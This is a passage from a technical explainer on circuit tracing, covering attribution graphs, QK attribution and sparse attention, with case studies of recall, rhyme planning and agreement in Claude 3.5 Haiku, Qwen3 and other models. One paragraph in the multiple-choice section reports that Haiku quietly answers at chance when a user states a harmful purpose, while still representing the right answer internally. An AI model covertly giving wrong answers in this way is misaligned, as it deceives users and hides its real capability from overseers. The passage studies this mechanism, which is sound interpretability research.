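For example, suppose a "Digital" feature has activation 3 and writes the vector $(1, 2)$. A head at the last token attends to "Digital" with weight 0.5, and its OV matrix swaps the two coordinates, which gives $(2, 1)$. A later feature at the last token reads the direction $(1, 0)$, whose dot product with $(2, 1)$ is 2. Without the rescaling, the edge is $3 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 3$. If the attention weight were zero, the edge would be zero too, however well the two features matched.

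Edges from tokens and errors have the same form, but use the embedding or error vector in place of the source's activation and decoder. Tokens and errors have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to an error node ends there unexplained.

The vector that reads the stream for an output node is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, subtract the average row over the vocabulary from this vector. This removes any effect that raises all logits equally, since such an effect doesn't change the probabilities. They include enough output tokens to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to ten tokens.

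One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, so the number of passes grows with the number of features, not the number of feature pairs. The program can also start from the outputs and move on to whichever features seem most influential so far. Hanna and Ameisen stopped after 7,500 features, and computing a graph then took seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model they studied (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two for the largest (14 billion).

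The gradient method of Marks and colleagues estimates how changing an SAE feature would affect the real model, including any shift in attention. The edges in an attribution graph are exact, but only for a model whose attention is held fixed. Testing whether the real model responds the same way requires a separate intervention.

### Adding up influence over several steps

An edge covers only a direct effect, but a token can also affect the output through a chain of features. To add up all the chains, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of the edges into the same target. Each entry of the resulting matrix $A$ is then a share of one node's input. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path, and the matrix

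$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

sums the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. $A$ covers paths of one step, $A^2$ paths of two steps, and so on. The series ends because the graph has no loops.

Consider a graph with one token, one feature and one output. The feature receives 3 from the token and 1 from an error. The output receives 4 from the feature and 1 from another error. Dividing by the totals gives these shares:

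| Edge | Weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|
| token to feature | 3 | 0.75 |
| error to feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| feature to output | 4 | 0.80 |
| error to output | 1 | 0.20 |

The token reaches the output only through the feature, so its influence is $0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.6$. The errors have a combined influence of $0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.4$. The replacement score is therefore $0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6$.

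The completeness score instead looks at each node's inputs and asks what share of them does not come from errors, giving more weight to more important nodes. The output has an importance of 1, and 80% of its input comes from the feature. The feature has an importance of 0.8, the same as its influence on the output, and 75% of its input comes from the token. The completeness score is therefore

$$\frac{1 \times 0.80 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.78 .$$

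Completeness is less strict than the replacement score because it counts an explained step even if an earlier step is unexplained. In a chain where each node gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error, completeness is 0.8 at any length, while the replacement score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for two steps and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ for four.

Both scores ignore the signs of the edges. If a feature receives $+5$ from one token and $-4$ from another, its net input is 1, but the tokens get shares of 0.56 and 0.44. Influence therefore measures how much a node contributes, and a reader has to check the original edges to see whether the node pushes the output up or down.

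### Pruning

A full graph is too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

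The researchers show how different pruning thresholds change the graph for another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Everything that pruning removed counts as error in the completeness scores.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

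Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, while cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12. The 27-node graph is small enough to take in at a glance, but over 40% of the weighted input to its nodes is missing.

Pruning can also make a graph look more complete than it is. In the small example above, the feature and the token together have 78% of the total influence of all nodes. The 80% rule keeps these two and drops both errors. The pruned graph then shows only a path from token to feature to output, although the scores still show that 40% of the influence on the output starts in errors.

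### Grouping features by hand

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and many of its features do nearly the same thing. In the trace for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts. But only its first letter matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore combine them into a supernode, a group of features that a researcher treats as one unit because they play the same role on a prompt.

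The researchers choose these groups by hand, sometimes because the features are active on similar text and sometimes because they have similar edges or promote similar tokens. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or by their connections in the graph, but no method gave all the groupings they needed. Different people could therefore draw different diagrams from the same graph. The researchers also leave out features they consider necessary but uninteresting, such as one for "this is a math problem" when tracing an addition. They do not measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagram explains. The completeness scores above are for pruned graphs, before this last selection.

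Later work has tried to automate the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces the manual work of labelling supernodes. *ADAG* (2026) presents a full pipeline that traces a circuit, clusters its features into supernodes and describes each supernode in plain language. Its experiments trace neurons, but the pipeline also works with other tracing methods.

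### The acronym from start to finish

Grouping the features makes the path to "DAG" short enough to follow. The tokenizer marks capital letters with a separate token, so the model has to produce the token "dag" rather than "DAG".

Attention heads carry the output of the "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" features to the last position, where it activates features for single letters. The "Digital" group feeds six features that promote an acronym starting with D, and the "Analytics" group feeds one feature that promotes an A in second place. These letter features feed others that promote "DA" followed by any letter, and then a "say DAG" group, which raises the logit of the output. In this 18-layer model, "Analytics" affects the output mostly through features in layer 13 and later.

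Every group also has a direct edge to the output, which runs through attention heads without passing through another feature. Features for being inside an acronym, and for an N at the start of one, also make the output more likely. They are part of the explanation because the model has to detect that an acronym is due and that its first letter is already there.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting which tokens the attention heads attend to. The graph cannot include that effect because the attention weights are frozen.

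### Cross-layer and per-layer graphs

The same procedure works with either kind of transcoder, but the choice changes the graph considerably. Ameisen and colleagues published example graphs for their 18-layer model, using a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders with 10 million features each. The path lengths, given earlier, come from an analogy about capital cities. The two scores come from the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

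| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so errors account for about the same share of a typical node's input in both graphs. The large gap in replacement scores probably comes from path length, since each extra step adds more error. If 80% of each input is explained, a path of 2.3 steps keeps $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of the influence. At 78% and 3.7 steps, it keeps $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both results are close to the actual scores, but this is only a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

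These are single examples, but the CLT also scores better on average over 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change the researchers tried, and adding more features brought diminishing returns.

A graph with a better score is not necessarily closer to the original model. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph contains a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows neither. If the original model works this way, the CLT graph is less accurate than the per-layer graph, even though its paths are shorter.

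### Tracing back from a concept

An attribution graph normally starts from an output token, but a model can detect properties of a text that don't show in the next word it predicts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then continues neutrally, so the model predicts "removed". A trace from "removed" would explain why the model predicted that word, but not how it detected the toxicity.

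Their method, concept-targeted attribution, starts from the score of a linear probe for a concept. The score is a dot product,

$$S = \theta \cdot x_\ell ,$$

where $\theta$ is the probe's direction and $x_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$. A logit is also a dot product with the stream, so the researchers only need to put $\theta$ in place of the unembedding vector and trace back from layer $\ell$. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Hanna and Ameisen point out that tracing from arbitrary directions could also help with questions that no single token answers, such as why a model refused a request.

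Palit and colleagues trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and built the graphs with CLTs. They chose the layer where the average score for texts with the concept rose most steeply. For each prompt, they made one graph from the probe and one from the output token. They then removed different sets of features and recorded the probe score and how often the model's top prediction changed. The table gives their results for two concepts on Gemma 2 2B.

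| Features removed | Toxicity score | Prediction changed | Truthfulness score | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| only in the output's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| in both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the two sets of features have clearly separate effects. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the probe's score by 60% and never changed the predicted token. Across all four concepts on this model, removing the features found only in the output's graph changed the prediction in 92 to 100% of cases and barely affected the probe scores. The separation is weaker for truthfulness, because most of the probe's score depends on features that the two graphs share. On Llama 3.2 1B, where the truthfulness probe reads the residual stream at layer 1, removing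 the features specific to the probe had almost no effect on its score.

The probe's choice of layer could explain part of the separation. Features in layers after the probe cannot affect its score but can still change the output, so removing them would look like evidence for two separate mechanisms regardless of their role.

Palit and colleagues also used 35 measures of the graphs' structure to predict the probe's accuracy at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the actual accuracy, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer's depth. In layers with accurate probes, influence was concentrated in fewer nodes.

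The toxicity graph explains why a probe can detect toxicity, but it does not show whether the model uses that information. Removing the same features did not change the predicted next token, so evidence that the model uses the information would have to come from some other behaviour.

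## Can tracing explain where attention looks?

An attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did, which is sometimes the step that most needs explaining. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting". The reason is probably induction, since the current token is "Aunt" and "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. Earlier studies of whole attention heads had already found this mechanism in small models, so in this case feature tracing explains less than a coarser method. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases the omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

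### Splitting an attention score into pairs

A head's attention score depends on two residual stream vectors, $x_i$ at the query position, where the head writes, and $x_j$ at the key position, from which it copies. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues use this property to split the score. They train SAEs on the residual stream, so that each vector is a sum of features, an offset $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$:

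$$x_i = \sum_a f_a d_a + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_c f_c d_c + b + \varepsilon_j .$$

Multiplying out the formula for the score gives the sum over feature pairs, now with the terms for offsets and errors written out:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big[\sum_{a,c} f_a f_c\, d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c + \sum_a f_a\, d_a^\top W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_j) + \sum_c f_c\,(b+\varepsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}\, d_c + (b+\varepsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_j)\Big].$$

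This breakdown is called QK attribution. The terms add up exactly to the score if one treats the rescaling of the stream as a constant. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar sum and splits each pair's term into the activations $f_a f_c$, which depend on the prompt, and a virtual weight $d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c/\sqrt{d_h}$, which belongs to the head.

Kamath and colleagues describe a case with two kinds of feature at each of the query and key positions. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The query position is the second "Mary" and the key position is "Sue". The table illustrates the sum for one head with invented numbers. Activations are in brackets, and each cell is the product of two activations and a virtual weight.

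| | Key: "token after 'Mary'" (3) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| Query: "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 |

The four pairs add up to 4.9, so the score is 5 if the offsets and errors contribute another 0.1. Almost all of it comes from two matches, one on the word "Mary" and one on the names of aunts and uncles. A head that compared only one direction at each position couldn't produce this table. Each cell would be a row number times a column number, so the product of the two diagonal cells would equal the product of the other two. Here the products are 6 and −0.06. Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern of two strong matches and weak cross terms in Haiku, along with several other contributions. One of these came from the query-side offset combined with general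 name features, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query.

How much attention "Sue" gets depends on the scores at every position, because the softmax normalizes across them. If "Sue" scores 5 and the only other position scores 3, "Sue" gets 88% of the attention. If the other position scores 7, "Sue" gets 12%, though its own QK attributions haven't changed. For the same reason, even a large term has no effect if it is equal at every key position. Researchers can compute the terms for the other positions too, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to pick out the ones that mattered.

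In many models, features in the residual stream also can't fully explain attention scores. These models use rotary embeddings, which change the QK matrix according to where the two tokens are, so part of the score depends on information that isn't in the residual stream.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

A model has many heads, and most of them have nothing to do with a given edge in the graph. To know which scores to explain, researchers need to know how much each head contributes to the edge. This is hard to compute in a graph built from transcoders, because an edge can span many layers and pass through several heads in a row. Suppose each layer has 12 heads. At every layer, a vector can stay where it is or go through one of the heads, so it has 13 options. Over ten layers, there are $13^{10}$ routes, or about 138 billion, not counting the different positions where the vector could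 stop on the way.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by placing SAE features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then pass through at most one head at a time. If source feature $s$ is at position $j$ and target feature $t$ is at position $i$ in the next layer, the part of the edge that runs through head $h$ is

$$f_s f_t\; a^h_{ij}\; \big(d_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, d_s\big),$$

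where $a^h_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight. This is called the head loading. Take a source with activation 2 and a target with activation 1, and suppose the term in brackets is 1.5 for each of two heads. If the heads attend to the source with weights 0.8 and 0.1, their loadings are 2.4 and 0.3, and a researcher would examine the QK attributions of the first.

The steps through MLPs are no longer linear, however, so an edge through an MLP may hold only for the prompt being traced. Kamath and colleagues accepted this drawback because they had tried keeping transcoders or putting SAEs only on attention outputs, and in those alternatives errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

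### Induction

For "Aunt Sally", the edges into the output "Sally" run through a small set of heads. The QK attributions of these heads combine a general match on names with a more specific match on the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where they entered the QK part of the chosen heads, so the OV part could still copy "Sally" as before. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, which is good evidence that the features affect where the heads attend.

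The name "Sally" doesn't by itself indicate an aunt, so the model must first move that information onto the token. The graph shows earlier heads doing this by matching features for first names on the query side at "Sally" with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side, and copying the "Aunt" information forward. Together, the two steps fill in the standard account of induction, but they don't explain the role of position. If a text mentions several people with titles, a name should attend to the nearest title, and Kamath and colleagues left open how the heads do this.

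The same kind of matching works for properties other than token identity. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines a poem in which a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV part then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction.

### Multiple choice

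Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. An ordinary attribution graph shows features for "B" feeding the output "B", but not how the model chose between the options. The QK attributions show that the relevant heads attend to "correct answer" features. These features raise the attention score slightly for any query, and more when the query side has features for answering a multiple-choice question.

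The researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in further tests also added them to the tokens of A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism. QK attribution thus helps explain how the model chooses a letter, but the researchers could not fully explain how it identifies 1945 as the correct answer. Features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the question both seem to feed the "correct answer" features, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

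A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used these heads to study why Haiku sometimes gives wrong answers to users who state a harmful purpose. On 129 two-option questions, the model's accuracy was 100% without such a statement and 48.1% with one, which is about chance. The model still seemed to represent the right answer, since the "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. But the heads no longer reliably attended to the correct option.

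The researchers traced the change to a query feature that is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This feature lowers the attention score of positions with "harm detection" features. In one head, the virtual weight between the two features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. Weakening the query feature restored accuracy to 93%, as did weakening it only on the query side of some heads in the middle layers.

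The evidence for the key side is weaker. Reducing the "harm detection" feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer, although adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. More features may represent harm than the researchers identified. They also did not explain how the errors interact with the query feature.

### Is a banana yellow?

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the expected mechanism, in which the model recalls the color of a banana and then compares it with the color in the question.

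Tracing back from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from features at the word "banana". The differences between these inputs don't explain the different answers, but the input passes through different heads, which the researchers call concordance heads in the yellow case and discordance heads in the red case.

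The QK attributions show how the color affects which heads attend to "banana". The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. When a head attends to "banana", its OV part turns the information there into a feature for a plausible or a discordant statement. The comparison therefore happens in the attention score, and a graph with frozen attention would show only the result of the comparison.

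The researchers tested this on the yellow prompt by weakening one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature on the query side of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head also changed the answer. Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" took stronger interventions. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that the model answers "Yes" only if every aspect matches.

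The same heads seem to check simple sums. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. A feature at "23" for numbers spaced five apart matches the "5" and raises the concordance heads' scores. With the "6", the same feature lowers those scores and raises the discordance heads' scores. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first computes the sum. They haven't established how many kinds of statement the heads can check. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which don't depend on SAE features, also support this account of the heads. They are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, similar content at the two positions raises a concordance head's score and lowers a discordance head's score.

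### One head on many prompts

A QK attribution explains one score on one prompt, and the head may do something broader or different on other prompts. Luger and colleagues examined one of the multiple-choice heads on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples where it attended most strongly. The head also helps to classify sentiment and to track which speaker comes next in a dialogue. In each task, features that mark some content as relevant match features for being about to produce that content. The tasks use separate sets of features, but the head's key weights map the different "relevant content" features close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they checked only a few examples and could not define the function precisely enough to test it.

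Another head has several functions, attending between the pieces of long words, between line breaks, and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The QK attributions for years pair the feature for "1" with features for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that correct attributions for individual prompts had not revealed.

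Features can explain attention that makes no sense from the tokens alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a". The largest term pairs an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature that an earlier head had copied to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. In this head, a mismatch between places often raises attention. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

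### New units for attention

If one head can have several functions, and one function can be spread over several heads, then heads are the wrong units, just as neurons may be in an MLP. Spreading one function over several heads is called attention superposition, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, whose features each move information with a weighted mix of a layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. But Luger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several are viewed together.

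Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't explain how the patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues therefore also tried to rebuild the patterns from matched features, where each query feature interacts with only one key feature. When each query feature and each key feature had a single direction, the team could not match the original patterns well using a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, no matter how many other features the team added.

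He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the whole attention layer instead. Their method, Lorsa, trains thousands of small heads to predict the layer's output, with only the most active ones in use at each position. The activation of head $h$ at position $i$ is a single number,

$$z^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w^h_v \cdot x_j),$$

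which multiplies a fixed output direction. For Pythia-160M, they replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at a time. In automated tests of interpretability, the new heads did about as well as SAE features. Roughly a quarter of them draw on several original heads. One, which performs induction for the word "you", is split almost equally between two. But both of those are recognisable induction heads themselves, so this example falls short of what Luger and colleagues are looking for.

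Each Lorsa head copies one kind of information, but why it attends where it does is still complicated. He and colleagues let groups of heads share QK weights to save parameters, but they could not give the QK part fewer dimensions than in the original heads without losing performance. Researchers therefore still need QK attribution to explain these heads. The same team, OpenMOSS, combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models, which its *Llamascopium* page dates to February 2026. The tool described in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* builds graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with attention units as nodes, and lists the feature pairs that contribute most to each unit's attention.

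In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, set out to replace all of GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder, one for queries and keys, one for the values that heads copy, and one for MLPs. The first kind learns separate sparse features for the query and key sides of a layer and uses them to rebuild the vectors that each head compares:

$$\hat q_h = b^Q_h + \sum_a f_a\, u^Q_{a,h}, \qquad \hat k_h = b^K_h + \sum_c f_c\, u^K_{c,h}, \qquad \hat s_h = \frac{\hat q_h \cdot \hat k_h}{8} .$$

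Here $u^Q_{a,h}$ and $u^K_{c,h}$ are the directions that the features write for head $h$. Any query feature can interact with any key feature, unlike in the matched design of Jermyn and colleagues. The training objective is to reproduce the attention pattern, whereas the SAEs of Kamath and colleagues are trained to reconstruct everything in the residual stream. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, so there are 100 to 400 feature pairs to examine for each score. If every part is replaced, errors may build up from layer to layer.

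Researchers can also explain attention without training new features. *ACC++*, a method from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, searches a single forward pass for low-dimensional signals in the residual stream that cause a head to attend from one token to another. It needs no replacement model, but researchers must interpret the signals without a ready-made dictionary of features.

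### Making the model's attention sparse

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrain the model so that there is less attention to explain, whereas the methods above all leave the original model unchanged. They give every attention connection a gate that is open with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key vectors and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping prediction loss below a set limit.

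The retrained GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, used 0.44% after retraining, and its loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29. On a task that required copying a string of letters, explaining 90% of the model's behaviour took 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original.

The researchers then trained CLTs on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge. Computing the contributions for one graph took minutes instead of hours, because most connections were exactly zero and could be skipped. This test required too much compute to run on OLMo-7B, so the gains for attribution graphs were shown only on GPT-2.

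For example, with the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carry 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the output "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Features for "opposite" and "large" determine the keys of the five heads, and features for bracketed words determine the queries.

This only partly agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found when Haiku completed a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big), although Draye and colleagues say that the two results agree. In Haiku, the important "opposite" features were on the query side. Weakening them there made the model predict French synonyms of "small", while weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a smaller effect. The two models may use different mechanisms, or the retraining may have changed GPT-2's mechanism. A nearly unchanged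 loss doesn't rule this out, because a model can make the same predictions by different steps. A trace of the sparse model therefore explains that model, and applying it to the original requires a separate test.

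## What has tracing shown about recall, planning and refusal?

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, recalls facts, writes rhymes and decides when not to answer. In the work discussed below, the only newer models that researchers traced feature by feature are open models from 2025, in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

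The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they highlight are successes. These cases can show that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not how often the model uses it.

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested their explanations by changing features in Haiku itself. To inhibit a group of features, they set its activation to a negative multiple of the original value. They had labelled and grouped the features before seeing any results. Their procedure blocks indirect effects up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer automatically respond as the graph predicts. The model's output is a better test because nothing forces it to match the graph.

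### Recalling a fact in two steps

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" feed a group of "say a capital" features. Both the "Texas" and "say a capital" features then feed "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes both steps but also uses some shortcut reasoning.

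Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model produce words that are not capitals. Running the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas activated a matching group of "California" features. When these replaced the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depends on the state features, since nothing in the Dallas prompt points to California. Some replacements needed higher activations, mainly when the new place was not a US state.

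Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues report in their joint study that groups working with small open models have reproduced many of the Haiku findings, although the behaviours are often less striking. Two-step recall has some of the best support. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) traced 100 two-step recall prompts in Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. A language model sorted each graph's features into groups and found a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. A human check found features for the right state or country in two of the other three graphs.

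The interventions are important because the language model that sorted the features also saw the prompt, so it could have guessed which state to look for. Setting the group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling it raised that probability, whether or not Gemma had originally answered correctly. These changes are also milder than the negative activations used on Haiku.

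*ADAG* reports a similar result for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer the Dallas question with "Texas", with 93% probability. The model apparently still found the state but no longer moved on to the capital. Many other groups in the graph concerned other states and hardly affected the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found another unstated middle step in a medical case. In the prompt, a woman in the 30th week of pregnancy has high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, and Haiku has to suggest another symptom to check for. Its answer is visual disturbances. In the graph, the features for pregnancy and blood pressure are the strongest inputs to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that is not mentioned in the prompt. The preeclampsia features are in turn inputs to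 features for other symptoms of the condition. A separate group of features represents disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

After the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the second diagnosis, so its answer depended on those features. It is less clear whether Haiku compares diagnoses as a doctor would. In another case, it asked a patient with signs of heart failure about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it had compared heart failure with the alternative.

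### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The model recalls Texas within a single forward pass. Planning is harder to establish, because something the model represents in one pass has to affect words it writes several passes later.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" runs through features at the line break before the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" feed features for "rabbit" and "habit", which feed the output at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

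The same "rabbit" features appear in the graph for the earlier word "like", where they contribute to features for comparisons. The researchers interpret this as the model working backwards from its chosen rhyme to words that lead up to it.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Changing the planning features affected the final word only when the change was made at the line break. The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For example, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

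These tests confirm that features at the line break can determine both the last word and the words before it. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so it is less clear how often Haiku plans. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the CLT missed some of the features.

### Does planning depend on model size?

Hanna and Ameisen turned the idea of planning into a definition with two conditions. A model plans for a word if it has an internal representation that

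1. causes it to output the word later than the next token (forward planning), and
2. causes it to write a context in which the word fits (backward planning).

For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and this representation may cause it to write "Austin" after "is". But the model would have written "is" even without representing Austin, so it has not planned backwards.

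One study tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on three tasks where the next word has to agree with a later one. Models tend to choose the more common form by default, so correctly choosing the rarer form is stronger evidence of planning.

| Task | Prompt | Correct continuation | Success on the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or an | "Someone who handles financial records is" | an accountant | none at 0.6B and 1.7B, over 80% at 14B |
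| is or are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | is 1 | poor up to 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el or la (Spanish) | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | el pulpo (octopus) | rises with size, never above 60% |

In the 14B model's graph for the first prompt, "accountant" features feed into features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero in cases where a model had succeeded, and multiplied them by five where it had failed. On the "an" examples, zeroing the features lowered the probability of the right article, and multiplying them raised it sharply. Neither change had much effect on the "a" examples, where the model can rely on its default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

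Planning features, such as an "accountant" feature that promotes "an", act largely through later features rather than directly. When the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker.

The smaller models usually produce the planned word, but in sentences such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number and the wrong verb. When the 4B and 8B models failed on "an", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. The Spanish task gave little evidence of planning, since the models had few planning features there and changing those features had almost no effect.

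Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead than agreement, which requires only a word or so. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of its couplets. Its graphs show little planning for most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that represent the approaching line end cause attention heads to attend to the first line and copy its rhyme sound.

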